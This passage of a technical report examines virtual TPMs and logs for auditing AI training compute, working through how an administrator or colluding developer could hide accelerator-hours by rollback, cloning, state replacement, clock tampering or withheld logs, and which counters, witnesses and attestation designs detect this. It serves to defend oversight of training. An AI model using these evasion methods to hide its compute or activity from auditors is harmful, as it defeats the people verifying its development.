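In *replacement*, the administrator gives a vTPM or virtual machine a state file that belongs to another. If machine A receives machine B's state, it can use B's keys, and its quotes carry B's identity. An auditor might then accept valid quotes from A as evidence of work that B did.

*Rollback* restores an old state of the vTPM and erases everything stored since then, including increases in counters that are never supposed to go down. *COCONUT SVSM* (Steffen and Garzarella, 2024), a talk about an open-source service module for confidential VMs, adds that rollback can undo updates to Secure Boot, which restricts the software a machine may start. The machine might then accept a bootloader that its owner banned after that state was saved.

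A *fork* is a pair of continuations of the same saved state. Both have the same keys, and each looks valid on its own. According to Wilde and colleagues, a fork can result from rollback or from *cloning*, running a second copy alongside the first.

Suppose a vTPM's state s0 includes a counter that reads 5, and two events, a and b, should each add one to it. If f is the function that turns a state and an event into the next state, the outcomes are:

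| What happens | Final state | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | f(f(s0, a), b) | 7 |
| Rollback to s0 between a and b | f(s0, b) | 6 |
| Cloning, with one event sent to each copy | f(s0, a) and f(s0, b) | 6 in each copy |

A vTPM would sign any of these values with a genuine key, so only someone who knew about both events could tell that a value of 6 was wrong.

A defense against rollback may not stop cloning, because a clone does not need to load an old state. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 TEE-based blockchain designs and found cloning weaknesses in three production systems. In two of them, rollback defenses did not fix the weakness. Nearly all the designs used SGX, but they expect the findings to apply to other TEEs with similar limits.

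### How SvTPM ties a file to a machine

A TPM chip belongs to a particular computer because it is physically attached to that computer. SvTPM, by Wang and colleagues, uses signatures to tie a vTPM to its virtual machine. When a customer creates a virtual machine, the customer generates a key pair and signs both the vTPM's enclave and the virtual machine's image. SGX can derive a sealing key from either the enclave's measurement or its signer's identity, and SvTPM uses the signer's identity. An enclave signed by another customer therefore derives a different key and cannot open the vTPM's state file.

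Wang and colleagues acknowledge that signing the enclave is not enough. If someone replaced the NVRAM file together with its matching enclave, the file would open normally and the virtual machine would use another machine's vTPM. SvTPM therefore also checks the signature on the machine image at power-on, so that the file, the enclave and the image all depend on the same customer's key.

SvTPM then makes another check through the cloud platform, which Wang and colleagues call a remote third party. Once the vTPM has opened its file, it sends the platform its identity and its measurement of the virtual machine. The platform compares the two to determine whether this vTPM belongs with this machine.

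Wang and colleagues do not analyze this binding with a dishonest platform or a dishonest customer, so what follows is inference from the published design. If the platform is the adversary, an auditor cannot rely on its comparison, because the administrator can approve a mismatched pair or ignore the result, and the design gives outsiders no signed record of the comparison. Sending the auditor both values and the enclave's attestation would help, but the measurement would still describe an ordinary virtual machine that a hostile hypervisor can alter.

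The signatures offer more protection when the developer is honest. The administrator lacks the developer's private key, so it cannot sign an enclave that would open the developer's files. But if the developer signed every enclave with one key, all of its enclaves on a given server would derive the same sealing key, and the administrator might still be able to swap files between two of the developer's virtual machines on that server. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate key pair for each virtual machine, which could mean thousands of pairs for a large training run.

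If the tenant is the developer being audited, sealing to the tenant's key gives the auditor almost no protection, because the developer can sign an enclave that reveals the attestation key. Sealing to the enclave's measurement would keep altered code from unsealing the state, but every customer running the approved vTPM on the same processor would then share a sealing key. A safer design would require both the right code and the right signer, as an access rule for Intel's hardware counters already can. Alternatively, the auditor could hold the signing key, which would stop the developer from approving new code alone, but the auditor would then have to sign every software update. In the in-house case, unless the auditor holds the signing key, a single company would hold it, run the comparison and own the disk.

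### SvTPM's two counters

A cloud provider cannot forbid rollback outright, because customers restore virtual machines from snapshots when something goes wrong. The vTPM's state has to go back too, or it will no longer match the machine. Wang and colleagues therefore let most of the state go back and protect only the values that must not be rolled back.

One example is *failedTries*, the TPM's count of wrong passwords. When the count reaches a threshold, the TPM refuses further attempts for a while. With a threshold of 10, someone guessing a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success before the lockout. If rollback can restore the count to zero, the guesser can eventually try all 10,000 possibilities.

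SvTPM's software counter keeps a second copy of this number outside the state that gets restored. In normal use, the copy changes with the original. After a restoration, SvTPM overwrites the old number with the copy. This adds almost no delay, but Wang and colleagues concede that the old number stays in place if SvTPM is interrupted before overwriting it. That is a serious weakness if the administrator is the adversary, because they can stop processes on the host at any time.

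The hardware counter is harder to defeat. SvTPM stores the count in a monotonic counter, which can only go up. Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller in the computer, provides this counter. The NVRAM file contains only the counter's identifier, so neither restoring the file nor interrupting the restoration changes the count. SGX also lets the enclave allow only enclaves with the same signer, the same measurement or both to access the counter.

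This protection has several drawbacks. The counters are slow, and there are only 256 of them. They also cannot count down, although under the TPM standard failedTries falls after a recovery period. SvTPM departs from the standard by leaving the count unchanged until it should return to zero, then destroying the counter and creating a new one. The new counter has a different identifier, so an older snapshot still refers to the destroyed one, and an honest customer who restored that snapshot could not access the count.

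Cloud servers no longer offer this option, at least in the form SvTPM used. Intel said in a support article last reviewed in August 2021 that server hardware has no Platform Services Enclave, the component that gives other enclaves access to the counters. Intel also removed these services from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit. SvTPM's prototype used version 2.3 on Ubuntu Linux. The interface remained available on Windows 10 machines, but that is of little use to a cloud that runs Linux and KVM.

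The removal also took away SvTPM's trusted clock. A TPM needs a clock to decide when a lockout ends. SvTPM kept time in milliseconds with a software clock, which it corrected using the Platform Services Enclave's time in whole seconds. Intel notes that some cloud providers now get trusted time from a remote source and use a TPM for counters. If SvTPM used a TPM for counters, it would again depend on the hardware chip it was designed to replace.

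The 2023 journal version of SvTPM (Wang et al.) separates problems that the 2019 paper had grouped together. Its abstract lists rollback of the NVRAM file, binding of the file, and rollback of the vTPM as three problems, and reports solving all three. The distinction is useful because an administrator could supply an old file at start-up without restoring a snapshot of the virtual machine. Any solution that used Intel's monotonic counters would face the same lack of support on servers.

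Even a working counter protects only the values tied to it, and an auditor mainly needs to know whether the vTPM's whole state is current. The vTPM could show this by raising a counter each time it saved its state and storing the new number in the file. An old file would then contain a lower number than the counter. According to *CVM-Store*, existing freshness services add between 1 and 76 milliseconds per counter update. A training job that saved one measurement every five seconds would wait at most about 1.5 percent of the time. If the job sent 100 commands a second and saved the state after each one, a 76-millisecond service could not keep up.

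### The ephemeral vTPM

SVSM-vTPM avoids the problem by saving no state between boots. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023), another version of the paper on this design, explains what saving state would have required. The service module would need code to encrypt and decrypt the saved state. At each boot, the customer would have to check the launch measurement and then supply the decryption key while the machine waited. The customer would also have to ensure that the state did not go to a virtual machine under an attacker's control.

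A vTPM that saves no state leaves the administrator with no file to replace and no old state to restore at start-up. Wilde and colleagues found that programs which save no state resist rollback but can still be cloned, and that temporary identities can tell the copies apart. Two virtual machines started from the same image would create different random endorsement keys, so neither could use the other's identity. A dishonest developer could still run both machines and show the auditor only the more favorable record.

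The drawback of an ephemeral vTPM is that it does not keep its identity across restarts. If 1,000 virtual machines each boot four times during a training run, the auditor receives 4,000 endorsement keys. Each key can have a valid AMD report, but the vTPMs don't show which four keys belong to the same machine. The auditor would need to get that information elsewhere and check a new key after every crash. Counters also restart at each boot, so the vTPM cannot keep a running total for a job that lasts longer than one boot.

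An ephemeral vTPM also loses its secrets, which complicates disk encryption. A computer usually protects its disk encryption key with a storage key that stays in the TPM, but an ephemeral vTPM has a different storage key at each boot. Narayanan and colleagues solve this with an intermediate key that the customer keeps.

The customer seals the disk key under the intermediate key. The sealed key never changes, so the customer can include it in the virtual machine's initial file system. At boot, the vTPM creates a new storage key and publishes the public half. After verifying the machine's attestation, the customer encrypts the intermediate key with that public key and sends it to the vTPM. Only this vTPM can decrypt it, so the delivery needs no secret channel. The vTPM then uses the intermediate key to unseal the disk key. The customer can prepare the keys on any TPM, and the same method works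 for other stored secrets.

The customer, or a service acting for the customer, must therefore take part in every boot. Steffen and Garzarella list unsealing disk keys among the things that do not work with an ephemeral vTPM. They disagree with Narayanan and colleagues mostly about convenience. Steffen and Garzarella want existing Linux systems to unlock their disks automatically with few changes, while Narayanan and colleagues accept an extra delivery at each boot.

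The administrator can still roll back the disk itself. Its key stays the same across boots, so an old copy of the encrypted disk would unlock just as the current one does. If the disk held training checkpoints, a newly created vTPM could attest the right software while that software resumed from an old checkpoint. An ephemeral vTPM keeps no state from the previous boot, so it can't detect the rollback.

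The major clouds have chosen persistent vTPMs instead. Suzaki (2026), in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, stored endorsement and attestation keys in the vTPMs of AMD SEV-SNP machines at four providers and restarted the machines. The keys remained on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud but not on Sakura, a Japanese cloud with an ephemeral vTPM. Intel TDX machines on Azure and Google Cloud also kept their keys. The tests could not establish how safely the providers store the keys while a machine is off.

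### Saving state in the service module

COCONUT SVSM's developers plan to give confidential VMs a persistent vTPM without trusting the host. The host would provide the disk space, but the service module would encrypt everything before writing it. The decryption key would stay on a remote attestation server.

Before the ordinary firmware and the operating system start, the service module sends the processor's attestation report to the server through a small program on the host. The server checks that the expected software is running on genuine hardware and returns the key. The module then decrypts the stored state, starts the vTPM with its old identity and lets the rest of the machine boot. To keep the host program from reading the server's reply, the module creates a key pair and the server encrypts the reply with the public key. The host can still prevent the machine from starting by blocking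 the messages.

Steffen and Garzarella propose a boot counter to guard against rollback. The server issues the counter's value, and the module stores it in the encrypted state, so a state from an earlier boot would contain an outdated value. They also propose that the server release the key only once per boot request, to guard against cloning. The customer would have to announce each boot to the server in advance, and the server would refuse the key to a second copy of the machine.

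The boot counter, as described, seems to leave long training runs open to rollback. It changes once per boot, but a vTPM may save its state many times between boots. If a machine ran for 30 days without a restart, states saved on day 2 and day 29 would contain the same boot number. After a crash on day 30, the server could not use that number to tell them apart. Preventing this would require a counter that advances with every save, which would take the extra time that *CVM-Store* reports.

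Counters don't determine who may use the state. *CVM-Store* argues that the trusted party must also verify which instance of a confidential VM may receive the storage keys, start the counters and resume the saved state. In a 2023 mailing list post, Glaze, a Google engineer, wrote that removing the host from the trust boundary requires an attested service to hold the sealing keys for persistent vTPM data, ideally one that never goes down and has an "unbroken chain of custody". A service under the developer's control could release the key twice or accept an old boot number, so the auditor would have to run the service or find an external witness that neither the administrator nor the developer controls.

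Published accounts of the project describe these protections as unfinished. A 2024 demonstration loaded a vTPM's state from an encrypted disk after attestation, but Steffen and Garzarella listed integrity, rollback and clone protection as next steps. Garzarella and Steffen (2025), in *Updates on Coconut SVSM*, reported that the module's vTPM was still ephemeral and that a Trusted Computing Group working group was discussing possible changes to the TPM specification. KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM*, a September 2025 talk announcement, promised progress on the persistent vTPM and mentioned live migration as a possible feature. Live migration would move a running vTPM's state between servers, so it would also need protection against copying. By October, code for encrypted storage and a persistent vTPM still needed review, according to Red Hat's *[SVSM] review upstream PR*, a development ticket.

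How a persistent vTPM gets its first state is another problem for auditors. In *SVSM vTPM*, Carvalho, Garzarella and Fanelli (2024) suggest that the virtual machine's owner create the encrypted storage with a ready-made vTPM inside. The launch measurement would not cover this storage, so the measurement would be the same whichever vTPM state the machine loaded. Red Hat has planned a tool to create such a state in advance, ideally on a computer without confidential-computing hardware.

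This arrangement suits an ordinary customer, who wants to know the vTPM's identity before sending it to the cloud. But in an audit, the owner may be the developer under investigation. Someone who creates a vTPM's state on their own computer can keep a copy of its seeds, recreate its keys and sign false quotes without using the cloud. Neither encrypting the storage afterwards nor a perfect boot counter would prevent this. The auditor could prevent it by accepting only endorsement keys that a vTPM had created inside an attested confidential VM, with an AMD report from that first boot as proof.

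## What does a rollback do to a log of compute use?

A log of compute use has to survive reboots, because a large training run lasts for weeks and its machines restart often. PCRs reset at every restart, so the log's latest hash has to be kept in the vTPM's NVRAM file. *Defending against VM Rollback Attack* (Xia, Liu and colleagues) similarly anchors a log in a hardware TPM, whose internal memory holds a hash that changes with each new entry.

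Suppose that one virtual machine coordinates the run and writes a log entry every hour. Each entry gives its own number, the time, and how many accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) are at work. The vTPM chains these entries in the same way as a PCR chains measurements. If e_n is the nth entry, it computes

`h_n = H(h_(n-1) || e_n)`

and keeps only h_n. As with a PCR, the auditor replays the entries and compares the result with a signed statement of the latest hash.

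### Why a valid signature can cover an old log

The first 480 entries of a 720-entry log also form a valid log. If the administrator restores the vTPM state saved at hour 480, the vTPM again holds the hash from that hour, h_480. It can sign h_480 together with the auditor's new nonce, so the signature is genuine and recent, but it cannot show whether there was ever a 481st entry.

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) explains why software inside a TEE cannot detect a disk rollback on its own. A running program can compare what it reads from disk with a record in its protected memory. An attacker can erase that record by crashing the TEE, and then roll back the disk. When the program restarts, it cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

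If a run uses 1,000 accelerators for 720 hours (30 days), a complete hourly log has 720 entries and shows 720,000 accelerator-hours. Suppose that at hour 696 the administrator stops the coordinating machine, restores the log and the vTPM's state from hour 480, and lets the run finish. The log gains 24 entries and ends with 504, which show 504,000 accelerator-hours. The missing 216,000 are 30 percent of the total. If the administrator also sets the machine's clock back nine days, the dates continue without a break and the run appears to have taken 21 days.

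An honest operator could cause the same loss by accident. If the machine failed at hour 696 and the operator restored a complete snapshot from hour 480, both the log and the model would return to their state at hour 480. The accelerators would still have run for the 216 hours in between, even though the team had to discard the results.

Replacing the vTPM's state could hide more compute use than rolling it back. The administrator might give the coordinating machine the vTPM state and log of a small job that used 50 accelerators for 100 hours. The auditor would then receive a valid log of 5,000 accelerator-hours. To detect the swap, the auditor would need to have recorded the vTPM's endorsement key when the run began, and even this would fail if the recorded key was the small job's.

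An ephemeral vTPM has no old state to restore, but it starts a new log with a new key at each boot. Restarts at hours 200, 480 and 600 would produce four logs, covering 200, 280, 120 and 120 hours. A developer who withheld the second log would show only 440,000 accelerator-hours, and the other three logs would pass every check. Each new log could start with the last hash of the previous one, but the new vTPM would need to get that hash from somewhere the administrator did not control.

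### What an external witness adds

An external witness, a party or service outside the administrator's control, can supply that hash. It regularly receives the log's entry number and latest hash, signed by the vTPM, and stores them with their arrival time. At the end of the run, the auditor checks that the final log has the same hash at each entry number the witness recorded.

With daily deposits, this check would catch the rollback in the example. The witness would already hold a hash for entry 504, made on day 21. The shortened log also has an entry 504, but it records a different hour, so its hash differs. The witness would also hold later hashes for entries missing from the shortened log.

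The administrator can still roll back to just after the latest deposit. If the witness receives a hash every w hours, at most w × 1,000 accelerator-hours can disappear unnoticed.

| Time between deposits | Most that can disappear | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 accelerator-hours | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 24,000 accelerator-hours | 3.3% |
| 1 week | 168,000 accelerator-hours | 23.3% |

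This limit holds for the whole run only if the witness also compares the entry numbers with its own clock. Otherwise the administrator could repeat the rollback between deposits. With daily deposits, it could erase 23 hours of entries each day, log one more hour and deposit the resulting hash. After 30 days, the log would match every deposit but contain only 30 entries, showing 30,000 accelerator-hours. A witness that checked for 24 new entries a day would detect this on the first day.

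Several auditors could share the witness's job, but they would have to compare what they received. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol, LCM, in which the users of a service jointly remember its latest state. A dishonest server can still split the users into groups and show each group a different history. But it can never merge the groups again without detection, so it has to keep their histories separate indefinitely. The users can expose the split by comparing histories through a channel that the server does not control.

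For example, a developer might send one country's regulator hashes from the full log and send another country's regulator hashes from a fork with 504 entries. Each history would look consistent until the regulators compared their latest hashes. LCM assumes that all users are honest and trust one another, which may not be true of treaty partners. A regulator might falsely report a mismatch, so each should keep the vTPM's signed statements as proof of what it received.

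The machines in a training cluster might also serve as witnesses for one another. *HarborMaster*, by Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, addresses rollback in clusters of TEE-protected machines, starting from the observation that a rollback violates causality. If one machine's log ends at hour 480 but another machine has a message that the first sent at hour 600, the two records contradict each other. An administrator could remove such contradictions by rolling back the whole cluster to the same hour, so an outside witness would still be necessary.

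### Counters on one machine or several

Many systems save a number with their data and detect old state by comparing that number with a counter that can only go up. A TPM chip has such counters, but they are slow and wear out. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) lists a write time of about 25 milliseconds and a life of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a write time of about 97 milliseconds.

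Neither delay matters for an hourly log, and even a counter limited to 300,000 writes would last 34 years. But logging an entry every five seconds would take 518,400 writes over a 30-day run, which could wear out one of the weaker counters.

A crash between raising the counter and saving the state creates a harder problem. Liu and colleagues explain that if the system raises the counter first, a crash can leave the counter one step ahead of the saved state, and the system cannot recover, whereas saving first lets an attacker exploit the interval to roll the state back. Raising the counter first is better for an audit because the uncertainty covers one entry, or 1,000 accelerator-hours, and the auditor can count that hour as used.

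A counter can show that the log should have 696 entries instead of 480, but it cannot recover the contents of the missing 216. Brandenburger and colleagues add that a hardware counter normally belongs to one server, so moving the job to another one requires help from a trusted party.

Sharing the counter among several machines avoids some of these limits. In ROTE, SGX processors on different machines keep counters for one another, so a program that restarts can retrieve its latest counter value from the others. An attacker has to reset all the participating machines to defeat the system.

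*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, uses a ledger instead of a simple counter. The cloud provider keeps the ledger in ordinary storage, while small programs called *endorsers* run in TEEs and hold the ledger's latest position in protected memory. To read the ledger, a client sends a nonce and receives the latest entry, along with a quorum of endorsers' signatures over the nonce and the ledger's end. The endorsers have no command to move their stored position backward. The service keeps running if a minority of endorsers crash, and the provider can replace endorsers without losing the protection against rollback. Angel and colleagues proved the core protocol safe with a program verifier.

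In a compute audit, the coordinating machine could append each hourly hash to a Nimble ledger. The endorsers guarantee that a particular ledger is current, but not that the developer has only one. The auditor would therefore have to record the ledger's name at the start of the run, so that a colluding developer couldn't later open another ledger and fill it with a shorter history.

### Copying the state or limiting the loss

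Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine, which copies disk writes to other machines and restores the missing data after a rollback. They distinguish *rollback detection*, which keeps a program from running on old data, from *rollback resistance*, which also lets it recover. Detection alone turns a rollback into a denial of service. An auditor would prefer resistance because it would restore the 216 missing entries.

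Rollbaccine works below the file system and requires no changes to the application. It waits for a write to be copied only when the application has asked for that write to be permanent, and copies other writes in the background. The logging software would have to request permanent storage for each entry, or a well-timed crash could erase the latest entry without any rollback. At least one machine must also keep the data, so an auditor would want to know whether one administrator could wipe all the copies.

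CRISP, from Hartono and colleagues, lets an application choose how much recent data to put at risk. It extends a system that runs ordinary programs in SGX, and combines many disk writes into one counter update. With the counter they modeled, an attacker has about 40 milliseconds to undo a write that the program treats as safe. A program can close this window by calling a check that waits until the counter has caught up. An hourly log should always use the check, because a rollback just after the software writes an entry could erase the whole entry.

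If CRISP finds a stored value lower than the counter's, it stops the program. The operator can then restore the correct files, or delete the stored ones and start again with a new counter. Starting again makes sense for a company whose database has failed, but it would let a colluding developer abandon an inconvenient log. The auditor would have to treat every new counter as a new log and ask what happened to the old one.

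*CVM-Store* includes a log designed for confidential VMs. Each entry contains its own counter value and the previous entry's, protected by a code that detects changes, so nobody without the key can reorder or substitute entries. A separate record of the first and last counter values shows whether someone has removed entries from either end. The system groups changes into *epochs* and reports each epoch to an external counter service. A crash can lose at most one epoch in the stricter mode and two in the faster mode.

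The log has a command that deletes its oldest entries to save disk space. A developer who controlled the application could use this command to remove the records of the first weeks of the run. The auditor would need to check that the log still starts with its original first entry, or approve only software that never uses the command.

*CVM-Store* could also protect the training checkpoints, so that nobody could pass off an old one as new. In a benchmark with a 105 GB checkpoint from a Llama 3 model, it saved data at about 6.5 GB a second, as fast as an ordinary file system. At that rate, each save would take about 16 seconds.

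### Does the administrator also run the counter service?

These systems were tested on different workloads, so their overheads are not directly comparable. The table uses the ROTE figure listed by Hartono and colleagues.

| System | Measured cost | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 1 to 3 ms per counter write with four servers | The processor maker; nobody may be able to reset every machine |
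| Nimble | Under 3.2 ms per request with storage in memory; about 30 ms per write with Azure's table storage | The processor makers; the provider only for keeping the service available |
| Rollbaccine | At most 19% in most tests; 71% of throughput in a mail-server test | The processor makers |
| CRISP | 17% less throughput than an unprotected database | The processor maker, the counter and the source of time |
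| CVM-Store | 7.3% to 9.7% if every operation waits for the counter; about 2.5% with the longest epochs | The processor maker, the counter service and whoever supplies the keys |
| LCM | 2% to 28% less throughput than an SGX-protected store | The processor maker and all the users |

A provider can run Nimble itself, because Nimble's safety depends on the endorsers' TEEs, not the provider's good conduct. This helps when the administrator is the adversary, but the auditor has to attest the endorsers and trust the hardware they run on. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks, arguing that customers who use TEEs in the cloud have already accepted that risk. An auditor may not have accepted it, especially in the in-house case, where the company under audit owns the building.

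ROTE is weaker in this respect if one cloud company owns all the participating machines, because its administrator might be able to reset them all. CRISP models its counter as a small device attached to the server. The initial setup ties the device to a key, so replacing it is detectable, but Hartono and colleagues allow the application's operator to control that setup. In an audit, the operator may be the colluding developer.

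*CVM-Store* assumes that the external counter service is honest. It also relies on a trusted party to attest each new boot, which took 188 milliseconds in tests, and to supply the storage key. The counter service blocks an administrator who attaches an old disk, but the trusted party can deliberately restore an old state by giving the service the matching epoch number. This party ordinarily represents the customer, so a dishonest developer could authorize its own rollback. For the log to serve as audit evidence, the auditor or another independent party would have to fill this role.

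Most of these systems run close to the application because they have to handle thousands of operations a second. A compute log needs only one update an hour, or 720 in 30 days. Even if the auditor's server were on another continent and took a full second to reply, the delay would be less than 0.03 percent of each hour. The auditor could therefore run the witness directly, without trusting a counter service in the administrator's data center. The systems above would still be useful for protecting checkpoints and other data that change more often.

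### Logs that allow rollback but record it

A training team may have good reasons to return to an older checkpoint, so the log has to keep adding entries after a rollback. In the example, entry 697 might record that the team restored the checkpoint from hour 480. The log would still reach 720 entries and show 720,000 accelerator-hours of use, but it would also show that only the first 480,000 and the last 24,000 contributed to the final model. Their sum, 504,000, was false as a total for the run but is correct for this narrower measure, so a regulator would need to specify which measure its rule concerns.

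Xia and colleagues designed a log of this kind for ordinary virtual machines. A small trusted layer beneath the hypervisor records every boot, resumption, suspension and shutdown, with the time and a hash identifying the machine's state. The hypervisor can restore a saved state, but it cannot resume from the middle of a running period, and every restoration appears in the log. If someone repeatedly restores the same snapshot to guess passwords, the log shows each time that snapshot resumed.

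The log also covers virtual machines that move between servers. A machine cannot run on a new server until its encryption key is transferred there, and both servers record the transfer. The owner can follow these records from the first server to find every part of the log, so the provider cannot hide a server. The owner has to trust the extra layer and the TPM, and assume that nobody physically attacks the server. Xia and colleagues expect the added work to matter little because boots and suspensions are rare.

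*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes Rebound, a system that goes further by controlling who may roll back and why. A separate program in a TEE approves each change of state, records who requested it, the reason and the exact effect, and ties this record to the latest counter value. Rebound needs a TPM, another hardware security module or a secure counter service.

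Burke and colleagues argue that an application cannot be the trusted source of evidence in its own audit, because it could omit, reorder or misdescribe events. A compute log has the same problem if the training program writes it. A separate, attested program should write the log, and it should handle checkpoint restores itself so that it doesn't depend on the training program to report them.

Keeping a list of approved checkpoints outside the protected state is also risky, because an attacker could present an old version of the list with its matching signature and bring back a checkpoint that the team had withdrawn. Rebound therefore includes the history and the approval rules in the latest protected state. In tests on a system for building and releasing software, it added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5 percent to complex ones. After 100 releases, an auditor's query took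 under 13 milliseconds.

### Measuring the hours

Compute use is the number of accelerators multiplied by the time they run, so a false clock can distort the total as much as missing entries can. If the log's clock runs 10 percent slow during a 720-hour run on 1,000 accelerators, the log contains only 648 hourly entries and omits 72,000 accelerator-hours, even without a rollback.

SvTPM could not use the processor's timestamp counter as its clock because the first version of SGX did not allow enclaves to read the counter, and in the second version, privileged software can manipulate its value. SvTPM instead uses a software clock, a thread that counts in a loop between corrections from Intel's platform service.

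The host decides when a thread may run, so an administrator could pause the thread that keeps SvTPM's time and make its clock fall behind until the next correction. On servers without Intel's platform service, SvTPM has no trustworthy time source for that correction. Even with the service, SvTPM measures the time since a reference point, not the calendar date. The service returns a number with each reading, and if that number changes, the enclave can no longer rely on the earlier reference point.

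Hartono and colleagues are more willing to use the timestamp counter. They trust it while an enclave keeps control of the processor, and suggest that the enclave get the time from an outside source again after an interruption. This may work for CRISP, which needs to measure short delays. But in a run of several weeks the administrator can interrupt the enclave as often as they like, so the log's accuracy would depend on the outside source. AMD's Secure TSC protects a confidential VM's time readings from the hypervisor, but *CVM-Store* cites research showing that it creates new ways to attack. An accurate clock also cannot replace a monotonic counter, because a log rolled back to an old state can continue with the correct time.

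An external witness can solve most of the timing problem, because it records when each deposit arrives. If 24 hours pass between two deposits but the log has gained only 22 hourly entries, the clock is slow or some entries are missing. The administrator can delay a deposit but cannot make it arrive before the vTPM has signed it. The witness's clock does not have to be especially precise, because a 10-second error in timing the use of 1,000 accelerators amounts to about 2.8 accelerator-hours.

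### A rule for gaps

None of these systems can force the administrator to keep a machine running or deliver its messages. When a deposit fails to arrive, the witness can alert the auditor the same day, but the missing deposit does not show whether the accelerators were idle or doing unlogged work.

Suppose crashes leave 18 of the 720 hours without entries. The log then shows 702,000 accelerator-hours, but the true figure could be as high as 720,000. If the auditor uses the logged figure, a developer can reduce its total by switching off the log. The auditor can prevent this by counting each missing hour as full use of all 1,000 accelerators.

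However, counting missing hours in full could be unfair to an honest developer. If a legal requirement applied above 710,000 accelerator-hours, a hostile administrator could push a run of 702,000 over the threshold by causing outages. The developer needs a way to show that the machines were off. This is easier for planned stops, because the software can record a shutdown and send the hash to the witness before the machine goes off, whereas a crash leaves no such entry.

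Xia and colleagues require the provider to explain an abnormal shutdown with other evidence, such as a crash log or a record of a power failure. That is reasonable if the developer is honest and the provider's records might show what happened. If the developer and provider collude, or are the same company, those records come from the parties under audit. The auditor could then accept explanations only up to a limit fixed before the run. With a limit of 1 percent, false explanations could hide at most 7.2 hours, or 7,200 accelerator-hours.

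A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold wants hours missing from the log to count as idle time, while one concealing a second project might prefer them to count as part of the declared run, which would explain what the accelerators were doing. The auditor should therefore count unexplained hours toward any limit on compute, but should not assume that the accelerators spent them on the declared run.

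## Which facts about a training run can be attested?

A log entry that gives the number of accelerators at work is useful only if the program that wrote it counted them correctly. Hash chains and witnesses protect the entry from later changes. An auditor who wants to judge whether it was true when written has to follow the evidence upward from the processor to the operating system, the training program, its data and settings, the accelerators and the cluster. A different component takes the measurements at each level, and each set of measurements is incomplete.

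### The processor and the operating system

The auditor learns from the processor's signed launch measurement that a genuine AMD or Intel processor with a known firmware version started a virtual machine from a known image. The signed report does not identify the building that houses the processor or the other servers there.

The launch measurement covers the operating system's kernel but doesn't show who entered the machine later. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and describes a platform for running AI programs inside CPU and GPU TEEs. Many companies manage their jobs with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs on large numbers of machines. A Kubernetes administrator can normally open a session with full privileges inside a confidential VM without changing the launch measurement. EnclaveX therefore releases decryption keys only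 to an approved application, not to the whole VM, and disables the kernel features that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

This protects an honest developer from an administrator. But a colluding developer might want a remote session, so the auditor would have to approve an image that lets nobody in. Two images that differ only in whether they allow remote sessions will have different hashes, but only someone who has examined both images knows which hash belongs to which image.

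### The training program

The launch measurement usually doesn't cover the training program. With a vTPM, the kernel would record the program's hash in a PCR. EnclaveX instead adds a kernel module, which first sends the processor's and GPU's attestation reports to an attestation service running in its own TEE. If the reports satisfy the customer's policy, the service gives the module a signing key. The module then hashes the application and sends the signed hash to the service, which releases the decryption keys if the policy lists that hash.

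The customer writes the policy, but in an audit the customer may be the developer under investigation, who could approve any program. The auditor would therefore have to control the policy and attest the service that applies it.

AICert, a framework from Mithril Security, comes closer to a TPM-based audit. According to *AIBoMGen*, it uses a TPM's boot measurements to tie the training settings, the dataset's hash and the finished weights into one proof. It supports fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) inside one predefined container, and gives only a coarse view of what happens while the job runs. The single container is inconvenient for developers, but it means an auditor has only one to review.

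A program can report false figures even when its hash matches. Suppose an approved script writes "batch size 512" in its log, but another line quadruples the batch before training. The hash matches, the log is intact and the signature is valid, yet the machine processes 2,048 examples per step. Only someone who read or tested the script would notice. Tan and colleagues similarly warn that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor in a finished model, which is a hidden behavior that a rare trigger sets off.

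The auditor therefore needs both the code's hash and a review of the code, with a new review after each change. If a team patches its training script 40 times during a run, the PCR will record 40 new hashes, and someone will have to review each patch.

### A signed statement that this data produced this model

Correct hashes of a script, a dataset and a model do not show that the script produced the model from that dataset. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, set out to attest this relation. Their definition of a training attestation has four inputs: the model's architecture, the training dataset, the training configuration (including the hyperparameters) and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. The output is the trained model, and the property to be proved is

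`model = Train(dataset, configuration, architecture, tokenizer)`

The evidence consists of a hash of each of the five items and, if the run used a GPU, a signed token from the GPU. Of the six kinds of training claim that Tan and colleagues list, this evidence covers the data and hyperparameters directly, and the code and software environment through the measurement of the virtual machine's image.

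PAL\*M runs training in a confidential VM based on Intel TDX. The TDX module measures the VM's image before the VM starts. The software inside hashes the inputs as they enter protected memory, trains the model and hashes the result. It then submits the operation's name, a challenge value and all the hashes as the VM's own data for the attestation report. The processor authenticates the report, and Intel's quoting enclave checks and signs it. The design has no vTPM because the software passes its hashes directly to the processor's reporting system.

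The verifier may not have requested the training and may see this evidence long after the run. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead of a verifier's nonce. An auditor who distrusts the administrator would want that timestamp to come from outside the data center.

If a dataset fits in the virtual machine's protected memory, the software can hash it once on loading. A larger dataset stays on a disk controlled by the administrator, who could change a record after the software hashes it but before the training uses it. PAL\*M instead hashes each record when it is read. But training usually reads records in random order, so a hash chain like a PCR's would end in a different value after every shuffle.

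The solution is a *multiset hash*, which gives the same result in any order. For n records it is

`MSH = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × ... × h(record n, n) mod q`

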